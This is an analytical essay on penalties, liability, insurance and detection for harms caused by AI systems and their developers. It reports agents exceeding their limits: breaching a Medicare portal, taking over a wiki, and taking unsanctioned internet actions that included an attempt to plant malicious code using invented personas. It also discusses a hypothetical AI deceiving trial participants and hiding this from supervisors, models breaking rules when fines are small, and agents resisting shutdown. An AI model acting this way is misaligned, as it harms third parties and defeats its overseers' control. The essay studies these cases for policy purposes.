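The government plans to bring in new legislation in 2027. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly. The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

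It will also consider making it a crime for a company to develop an AI model that engages in harmful conduct if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Because this would be a fault rule, nobody would have to calculate a precise multiplier.

The multiplier principle might suggest a small penalty for the Medicare breach itself. Suppose investigating and repairing it cost $500,000, and one such breach in ten would normally lead to a penalty. If Australia had discovered the breach, the penalty should have been $5 million. Since OpenAI reported it first, the penalty should be about $500,000, plus something for the delay. The principle ties the penalty to the harm, not the company's wealth, and even a very rich company will fix a fault if that costs less than the expected penalty. Toby Walsh, an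 AI researcher who wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, says the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But a much larger penalty would need a different justification, such as the risk of a greater disaster that an incident like this reveals.

### Incidents without a denominator

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An enforcer can't calculate *p* from that number, because nobody knows how many cases OpenAI missed or kept to itself. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) makes the same point about the whole public record. It examines the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute, but doesn't estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because it could cover only cases that had been disclosed.

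Disclosure may be incomplete. A swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

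The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that found agents misbehaving in its own tests in July, did publish how many runs its incidents came from. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

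| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs, but this is the rate of offending in the test, not *p*. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The runs weren't independent either, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

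Anthropic found its incidents by auditing more than 140,000 evaluation runs by hand, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. It has disclosed four cases in which its models reached real systems. If the audit covered all four, the rate is about one run in 35,000, nearly 3,000 times lower than in the British test.

Using the wrong incident rate would make an estimate of *p* badly wrong. Suppose deployed agents carry out a million tasks and the authorities penalise ten incidents. At AISI's rate, there would have been about 82,000 incidents, so *p* would be 0.01% and the multiplier about 8,200. At Anthropic's rate, there would have been about 29, so *p* would be 35% and the multiplier just under three.

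In AISI's test, general security monitoring had flagged only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions by the time the institute stopped the exercise, although it might have flagged others later. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where data comes from, and this led staff to the first run. They found the other nine by reviewing all 122 runs.

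A regulator could measure this step for deployed systems by randomly sampling a company's logs and checking how many of the incidents found there the company had already identified. It could also have testers stage harmless imitations of harmful acts and count how many the company catches. Neither method would cover harms that leave no recognisable trace in the logs, such as the missed tumours, and both measure only the early steps towards a penalty.

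### Maximum fines and reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act allows by far the largest fines of the three main laws regulating the most advanced AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Separate fines for prohibited uses of AI go up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

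Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss doesn't count. Reports on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are usually due within 15 days. But amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so this duty will have little effect before then.

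California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

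The table gives the lowest workable *p*, which is the harm divided by the most that the company can be made to pay. The harm is either $500,000, the amount assumed for the Medicare breach, or $100 million. The last column adds full compensation for victims to the fine and assumes that the same *p* applies to both. One euro is counted as one dollar.

| Law | Maximum fine | Least *p*, $500,000 harm | Least *p*, $100m harm | Least *p*, $100m harm, with compensation |
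|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20bn | €600m | 0.08% | 17% | 14% |
| EU AI Act, turnover up to €500m | €15m | 3.3% | None | 87% |
| SB 53 | $1m | 50% | None | 99% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 50% | None | 99% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 17% | None | 97% |

The European fine could deter a large company even if most harms went unpunished, but the American fines could not. In the United States, nearly all the deterrence for a $100 million harm has to come from civil suits. Neither state law gives victims a new right to sue, but they can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products. If a court added punitive damages of nine times compensation, the lowest detection probability *p* at which the total penalty under SB 53 would still deter the company would fall from 99% to about 10%.

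These figures make the American laws look stronger than they are, because the laws fine developers for breaking rules on safety frameworks and reporting, not for the harm itself. A developer that followed its framework and reported on time could cause $100 million of harm and owe no fine. The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable in California, where the listed incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

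A better test of the American fines is whether they make staying silent more expensive than reporting. Suppose a company has a reportable incident and a 10% chance of being exposed if it stays silent. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty for silence is $100,000. Reporting could easily cost more than that in lawsuits and lost customers. The company may be liable for several violations at once, for example if it also publishes a false statement, but it would take dozens of them to make much difference to a firm with billions in revenue.

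### Making cases easier to prove in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive raises *p* instead of the penalty. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. A person injured by an AI application can sue its manufacturer without working out whether the defect was in the application or the underlying model. If the model was defective, they can also sue its developer.

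Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them in two ways. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. And the court must presume certain facts in the claimant's favour, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption:

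- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- Either or both of these hold if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

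The third presumption matters most for AI, since even a model's developer often can't explain why it produced a particular output. Suppose 20% of people injured by an AI system suspect that it caused their injury, 30% of those sue, and 10% of those who sue can prove their case. Then *p* is 0.6%. If the presumptions raise the last figure to 60%, *p* rises to 3.6%, and the multiplier needed falls from 167 to 28. But the directive only provides for compensation, with no multiplier, so the company would still expect to pay for only 3.6% of the harm.

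It also does nothing for people who never suspect that an AI system harmed them, and it helps little with the missed tumours, because a one-in-six chance is not "likely". Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. The shoppers who each overpaid $3 would get nothing, because purely financial losses don't count. The Medicare portal case would not be covered even in Europe, because the victim was a government agency and OpenAI had not put the agent on the market.

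The rule on missing evidence also has a gap. A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that never kept logs has nothing to withhold. The AI Act will partly close the gap by making providers of high-risk systems keep logs for at least six months. But victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the company may have lawfully deleted the logs before they sue.

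### Would multiplied penalties discourage companies from looking?

Much of what the public knows about misbehaving AI agents comes from companies that searched their own records. OpenAI went back through billions of runs, though no law required it to, and has notified dozens of third parties about its models' actions. If every incident it found had carried a fine of 20 times the harm, its managers might have decided not to search. This is a serious objection to multiplying penalties for AI companies, because monitoring also helps them prevent harm.

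Suppose each incident does $1 million of harm and outsiders trace 5% of incidents to the company. The company can set up monitoring for $50,000 per incident. It would then find half of all incidents and have to report them, and outsiders would trace 5% of the rest. The company would use what it learned to reduce the harm to $600,000 per incident. Monitoring is worthwhile for society because it prevents $400,000 of harm per incident and costs only $50,000.

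| Penalty rule | Company's expected cost per incident, no monitoring | Company's expected cost per incident, with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The harm, however the case comes to light | $50,000 | $365,000 |
| 20 times the harm, however the case comes to light | $1m | $6.35m |
| The harm if the company reports first, otherwise 20 times the harm | $1m | $650,000 |

In the second row, monitoring costs the company more than $5 million per incident, so the objection is right about a multiplier that applies to every case. But monitoring doesn't pay in the first row either, even without a multiplier. Any penalty that a company incurs by monitoring gives it a reason not to monitor, and keeping penalties low weakens that reason without removing it. The German wiki case also suggests that companies have reasons to keep quiet even when they don't expect a large fine.

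The third row applies the self-reporting rule from the previous section. Monitoring now saves the company $350,000 per incident, which equals society's gain from monitoring. The company saves this amount because it pays the multiplied penalty for incidents it failed to find as well as for those it hid.

Most existing reporting duties begin only when the company discovers the harm. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never checks its logs may never have to report. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it didn't find the breach until 54 days in. Under a 15-day rule counted from discovery, its notice would have been only 14 days late. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the law has to penalise unreported harm whether or not the company knew of it, or require companies to monitor for harm and check that they do.

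The penalty ceiling can also make the reply fail. In the third row, the penalty for an unreported incident at a company that monitors is $12 million, which is within the European limit but 12 times the maximum fine in California. With a $1 million fine, staying silent would cost the company $50,000 on average, and reporting the incident would cost $600,000. The state could charge less for reported incidents, but then the company would have less reason to prevent them.

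Companies also worry about consequences besides the fine, such as lawsuits that use their own reports against them. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing rules that limit how agencies may use information about cyberattacks. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records. Such protections make reporting less risky for companies without excusing the harm, as long as victims can still find out enough to claim compensation.

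The figures in the third row depend on outsiders tracing some incidents without the company's help. If they traced one in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the penalty for an unreported $600,000 harm would have to be $600 million. In the Medicare case, the Australian authorities hadn't noticed anything before OpenAI's email arrived. If random inspections of company logs caught one incident in ten, the penalty would fall to about $6 million, so for harms like this the inspections need to come before the multiplier.

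## AI disasters after which no penalty can be collected

If an AI system helped terrorists spread a virus that killed a million people, everybody would know about the deaths without any inspectors, and investigators might well trace the attack to the model. But a court couldn't collect the full penalty, because the developer would owe far more than it owned. After a large enough disaster, there might be no working court to sue in.

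Suppose a firm can pay at most $100 billion, and deploying its new model carries a 0.2% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to other people is $2 billion, but the firm's expected payment is only 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million. Multiplying the damages by ten would raise the award to $10 trillion, but the firm would still pay $100 billion. If the disaster also disabled the courts, the firm would pay nothing, so *p* would be zero and the multiplier 1/*p* would be undefined.

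The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema that an AI company, like any judgment-proof injurer, has no financial reason to make a disaster less severe if no penalty could be collected afterward.

Insurance increases what victims can collect, but the total is still far less than a disaster could cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the largest policies pay out a few billion dollars, and that even a company with several policies has no more than about $20 billion of cover. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times as much. Anthropic's IPO filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

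### Could AI firms pay $20 billion?

Trout asks whether the leading AI developers would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly would not be, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions.

A $20 billion bill would plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. Most of their assets are algorithms, brands and skilled staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the disaster didn't scare off their investors. These judgements rest on finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. Anthropic is far larger now, so such a bill is much less likely to bankrupt it.

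Trout concludes, with some surprise, that limited assets are not the industry's main problem at this scale. The race for market share and the overconfidence of founders probably matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

That is a good reason not to expect too much from any financial penalty. But the harm could be greater than the $20 billion limit of insurance. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets of even the biggest companies on Trout's list.

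### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

A firm that risks a disaster after which no penalty could be collected will often cause a smaller accident first, one it can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages for the smaller accident, to charge the firm for the larger risk it took.

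The proposal starts with strict liability. Under a fault rule, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, which is very hard when nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Courts also don't usually ask whether the developer should have built the system at all. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil argues that training and deploying some AI systems should also count as abnormally dangerous. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

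Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors put up the capital instead. This gives a cautious outsider a say when a firm's managers don't believe in the risk. But it depends on insurers being willing to sell, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes them as pulling back.

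Punitive damages are the most original part of Weil's proposal. In his example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. This is a near miss because a system that would do this might have done something far worse, and the company couldn't have been confident that it wouldn't.

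Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for the punitive damages due to one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P/*C*T) × (*E*P/*E*A)

- *N* is the expected uncollectable harm, the chance of each disaster times its size, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the firm trained or deployed the system.
- *C*P is the plaintiff's own compensation.
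- *C*T is the total collectable harm to be expected from the system.
- *E*P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves the risk of disaster, *E*P is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10%, *E*P is 0.2.
- *E*A is the average of this measure over all the collectable harms.

### A worked example

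Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. *N* is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. All the injuries are of the same type, so *E*P/*E*A is 1. Each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the collectable harm and therefore receives a hundredth of *N*, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

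The last part of the formula matters when a system causes several types of harm. Suppose the system also made billing errors that cost another 100 people $100,000 each, and that *E*P is 1 for the deception but only 0.2 for the billing errors, for an average of 0.6. Each deceived participant then gets $16.7 million and each overbilled customer gets $3.3 million, and the total is still $2 billion. Most of the money goes to cases where preventing the small harm would also have made the disaster less likely.

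In this example the multiplier principle would add nothing to compensation, because the participants know who hurt them, and if they are sure to sue and win, *p* is 1. Weil's award is 200 times compensation because it accounts for the risk of a disaster that never happened. Conversely, a harm that usually goes unnoticed but has no connection to any disaster calls for a multiplier and not for Weil's damages.

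The chance of punishment still matters, because the firm must expect to pay $2 billion when it decides whether to deploy, before it knows whether there will be a near miss. If the chance of a near miss was only 10%, the expected collectable harm was 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. With that figure for *C*T, the formula gives each plaintiff $200 million. The punitive damages total $20 billion, which the firm had a 10% chance of paying. Weil suggests that courts simply use the harm the system has actually done, but this gives the right total only if a near miss was certain.

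The table leaves compensation aside and assumes that the firm and its insurers can pay $20 billion.

| Chance of a near miss that leads to a penalty | Punitive damages needed | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2bn | $2bn |
| 50% | $4bn | $2bn |
| 10% | $20bn | $2bn |
| 1% | $200bn | $200m |
| 0 | No case to bring | 0 |

So Weil's proposal also works only if the chance of a punishable near miss is at least *N* divided by the most the firm can pay, which comes to 10% here. If near misses are also hard to detect, the chance of punishing one is lower still.

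### Disasters with no near miss

A very capable system might behave well until it could cause a catastrophe, and a less capable one might never come close to causing one. Filan (2024) raises this worry with Weil in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Weil replies that even dangerous systems may act too early, because they have narrow or short-term goals or because they expect their developers to retrain them. A system might also try to seize control and fail. He adds that companies only have to expect near misses, and that ideally they take enough care to prevent them.

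Even so, Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the damages he proposes can't control risks that are unlikely to give a warning, and those may well be the worst risks. The insurance requirement helps a little, because the firm has to pay a premium before anything goes wrong. But an insurer would charge too little if it expected no near misses and knew that its own losses in a disaster were capped at the policy limit.

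Firms might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger, for example by training a system not to deceive people in the situations that lead to lawsuits. Weil admits to Filan that this worries him. His formula offers some protection, because making the small accidents less harmful doesn't reduce the total punitive damages. In the table, a firm that cuts the chance of a near miss from 50% to 10% also saves nothing, as long as courts notice and raise the damages. But cutting the chance from 10% to 1% lowers the firm's expected payment by $1.8 billion, even though the risk of disaster hasn't changed.

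If courts always awarded $2 billion, as in Weil's worked example, suppressing near misses would save the firm money from the start. Cutting the chance of a near miss from 100% to 50% would reduce its expected liability by $1 billion. The weight *E*P/*E*A doesn't fix this, because it only divides the total among plaintiffs. If all of a firm's near misses have the same weak connection to the disaster, the weight is 1.

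### Estimating a chance of one in 500

Juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. A $2 billion award based on a 0.2% chance of disaster would shrink to $200 million if the jury put the chance at 0.02%, and grow to $20 billion if it put the chance at 2%.

Weil has several answers. Testers could list the ways a system might cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. They would then multiply those chances by the harm and add up the results to get a minimum for *N*. Juries would hear competing experts, as they do in other technical cases. The juries' estimates needn't be accurate each time, as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction.

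Random estimation errors distort the multiplier more than they distort Weil's damages. His award rises in proportion to the estimated chance of disaster, so guesses that are too high and too low cancel out on average. The multiplier is 1/*p*, so random errors in *p* raise it on average. Weil's damages lose this advantage if the court must also divide by the chance of a near miss.

Weil's best reply is that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict to be. A jury makes that estimate later, after seeing how the system failed. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

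The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a set formula that raises damages for each item on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary, though he would welcome a statute with a better formula.

### What American courts allow

Punitive damages in the United States generally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. Constitutional limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages are an equally serious obstacle. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages of nine times compensation would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

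Weil doesn't expect judges to make the change. He points out to Filan that they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell's advice on punitive damages either. He has more hope for legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and announce the rule before the first case. A statute might also survive a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court objects partly because defendants lack fair notice. Only a legislature could impose the insurance requirement.

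Wrongful death law would also need to change. In almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of a life to the person who lost it. If courts applied this law literally, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would remain to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that courts would read the law so literally, but would amend the statutes anyway.

Even good American law would reach only some developers. A foreign company may have no assets in the country where the harm occurs, and governments are often immune from suit.

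### Collecting the money in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would send a clear enough signal, and suspects that companies would see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. In the example above, the fee would be $2 billion whether or not a near miss followed.

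The government would set the fee by surveying independent experts and the developers. It would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. This method is designed to make honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out each firm's own answer when calculating its fee.

The fee avoids the near-miss problem entirely, which is a big advantage. But the experts have to judge a system before it has failed, without the evidence a jury would have. The fee also encourages safety only if it falls when a developer makes its system safer. A fee based on computing power alone would just encourage smaller training runs.

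Friedman would raise the penalty ceiling instead. If one firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the other leading AI firms would have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying larger shares. With five firms that could each pay $100 billion, the ceiling would be $500 billion, and each firm would have a reason to watch its rivals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that AI companies jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and review its members' incidents. Neither scheme could pay for a $16 trillion disaster, so both depend on mutual supervision to prevent one.

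### When the right incentive is not enough

Suppose all these problems were solved and every firm expected to pay $2 billion for a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A firm that expected to gain $3 billion from its system would still deploy it. Under the theory of optimal deterrence, that is the correct decision. But if 100 firms did the same and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

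This way of thinking works well for leaks and traffic accidents because there are many of them. The payments roughly match the harm over time, and an enforcer that has set the penalty too low will see the accidents and raise it. Nobody can correct the penalty after a disaster that kills most of humanity, so it has to be right the first time, and so do the beliefs of the people it is meant to influence. Weil concedes that if a system looks safe on all the evidence and then kills everyone, no policy short of a ban on building such systems would have helped.

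*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of agreements between states to show that deterring an act can be very different from preventing it. Two rival countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI, and either could secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and both are back in a race. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from resuming without being found out in time, and 1.0 from the race.

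A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or 32%, so any higher chance is enough to deter cheating. At 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

A government with exactly Gan's payoffs would never attempt a breakout. But one that valued a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2 would cheat, and would probably go undetected. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating would be worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying.

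Making a breakout unlikely to succeed takes much more monitoring than making it unprofitable. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success from 68% to 10% at the start of the pause takes six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. The requirement also grows during the pause, because computing power keeps increasing and a secret programme can catch up faster. In Gan's example, after about 19 months even the monitoring needed for simple deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

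## AI systems as the party to be deterred

So far, the party facing the penalty has been a person, a company or a state. But an AI agent broke into the Medicare portal without anyone at OpenAI deciding that it should, which raises the question of whether a penalty could change the agent's own behaviour.

Penalties could change an AI system's behaviour in two ways. Some agents may anticipate a penalty and weigh it against what they would gain, much like Becker's offenders. Developers can also penalise behaviour during training, which makes it less common even if the system never anticipates a penalty. The multiplier principle makes sense in both cases, but it runs into different problems in each.

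### An agent that counts the penalty as a cost

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, imagine a trading agent whose only goal is profit. It learns to make more money by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them. This is market manipulation, but the people who built and used the agent neither intended nor foresaw it, so nobody is criminally liable. Nerantzi and Sartor propose an "AI deterrence paradigm", separate from criminal law, that sets aside blame and aims only to deter the agent.

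Their agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. In their example, honest trading is worth 2 units. Manipulation is worth 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages the user's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6,

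so the agent manipulates the market. If detection also brings a sanction of 100, manipulation is worth −10.4 and the agent trades honestly.

In this example, any sanction above 38 would be enough, because the expected value of manipulation, 9.6 − 0.2*F*, would then be less than the 2 from honest trading. If the manipulation did 4 units of harm, the multiplier principle would set the penalty at only 20, and manipulation would still be worth 5.6. Nerantzi and Sartor want complete deterrence, like Bentham in his £10 example, because they see nothing worth preserving in market manipulation. They say the sanction must exceed the offender's gain, but it also has to make up for the chance of escape. A sanction of 11 exceeds the gain of 10, yet it would leave manipulation worth 7.4.

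They would still keep the sanction finite. An agent may have a good reason to break a rule in an emergency, and investigators may blame the wrong agent.

An alternative is to build agents that simply obey the law. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is possible but see advantages in treating the law as a set of costs. Developers would need only one decision-making mechanism, and the agent could still do things that civil law tolerates at a price, such as breaking a contract and paying damages. Nerantzi and Sartor also suggest a hybrid that forbids the worst crimes and attaches very high penalties to lesser ones.

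The hybrid seems better for anything society wants to stop altogether, because a prohibition doesn't depend on *p*. Even with a sanction of 100, the trading agent would go back to manipulation if it thought its chance of detection was below about 8%. It could also look for ways to reduce the chance to that level, as companies do.

### What an AI system has to lose

An AI system normally owns nothing, so no court can collect a fine from it. The trading agent responds to the sanction only because its designer made it count the user's losses, and Nerantzi and Sartor accept that users might pay civil penalties. The scheme therefore depends on people having a reason to build agents this way. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime*, a research project with a book due in 2027 or 2028, would punish only the people who fail to build in such a mechanism or who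 delegate carelessly.

Lemieux and Abouzeid found no case of classical deterrence in the 2026 incidents they examined. Developers, their partners and the victims bore the consequences of the agents' actions, while the agents bore none.

Some people object that penalties work through fear and pain, which AI agents may not feel. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that deterrence only requires an agent to behave in ways that tend to bring about its goals. Even so, the penalty has to take away something that matters to those goals, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom.

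One way to deter AI systems is to give them something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they may do. That sum would cap the penalty. If an agent held $20,000 and could do $5,000 of harm, it could pay the full scaled penalty only if the probability of detection were at least 25%. Kolt warns that such designs could backfire, since an agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with its user. An agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it.

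An operator can also penalize an agent by stopping it before it finishes its task. This penalty doesn't require the agent to have money, but the agent can lose no more than the value of finishing. An agent that expects to fail has nothing to lose, like a judgment-proof company.

### How models respond to threatened fines

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether twelve language models respond to fines as deterrence theory predicts. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

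Some versions of the instructions described a fine and the chance of an audit. The last column shows how likely the fine would have to be for the violation to no longer be profitable.

| Fine | Chance of an audit, as described | Break-even chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

When the instructions stated the rule neutrally, mentioning the small, unlikely fine lowered compliance in half the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance, for example, fell from 93% to 40%. When the instructions stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with no fine or with the large one, but only 34% of the time with the small one.

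Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. If agents only weighed expected gains against expected penalties, adding a small fine should never increase violations. One possible explanation is that models told nothing about enforcement assume it is serious, so learning of a weak fine lowers the penalty they expect. If so, telling agents about a low *p* without also multiplying the fine could lead to more violations than telling them nothing.

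The fine and the chance of an audit rose together, so the experiment can't show whether multiplying the fine would help. No model faced a large fine with a low chance of an audit, which is the combination the multiplier principle relies on.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) hints that models may respond more to the severity of a risk than to its probability. The model o3 checked for safety problems 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% of the time when it was severe. Varying the stated probability of harm changed the checking rate by at most 21 percentage points in any model. But the study tested risks of harm, not threats of a penalty, and the size of each effect depends on how far the experimenters varied the severity and the probability.

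Models may also fail to anticipate punishment that people would anticipate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) looks at a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. Allowing punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but AI agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

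### Multiplying penalties in training

Penalties in training don't require the model to own anything. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, the developer scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A penalty is a deduction from the score, and it can change the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't know the rule or expect to be caught.

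Let *h* now be the deduction the developer would make for each act of misconduct if it caught every one. Checking every attempt thoroughly is expensive, so the developer audits a random share *p* of attempts and deducts *h*/*p* for each act of misconduct it finds. As with a fine, the average deduction per act is then *p* × *h*/*p*, or *h*.

The developer has a big advantage over a court here because it chooses what share of attempts to audit, and so knows that part of *p*. It still has to know how often an audit detects misconduct. If it audits 10% of attempts and the audits miss half of the misconduct in them, *p* is 5% and the multiplier should be 20.

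The average deduction is right, but individual deductions vary a lot, as fines do when few offenders pay. Their variance is *h*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the standard deviation is 1.7*h* when *p* is 25% and about 10*h* when *p* is 1%.

This matters because the algorithm learns from a limited number of attempts. To bring the standard deviation of the average deduction down to 0.1*h*, the developer needs 300 independent acts of misconduct when *p* is 25%, and 9,900 when *p* is 1%. The number of acts it has to catch increases much less, from about 75 to 99. Rare audits therefore make training slower and noisier, but they don't make the average penalty too low.

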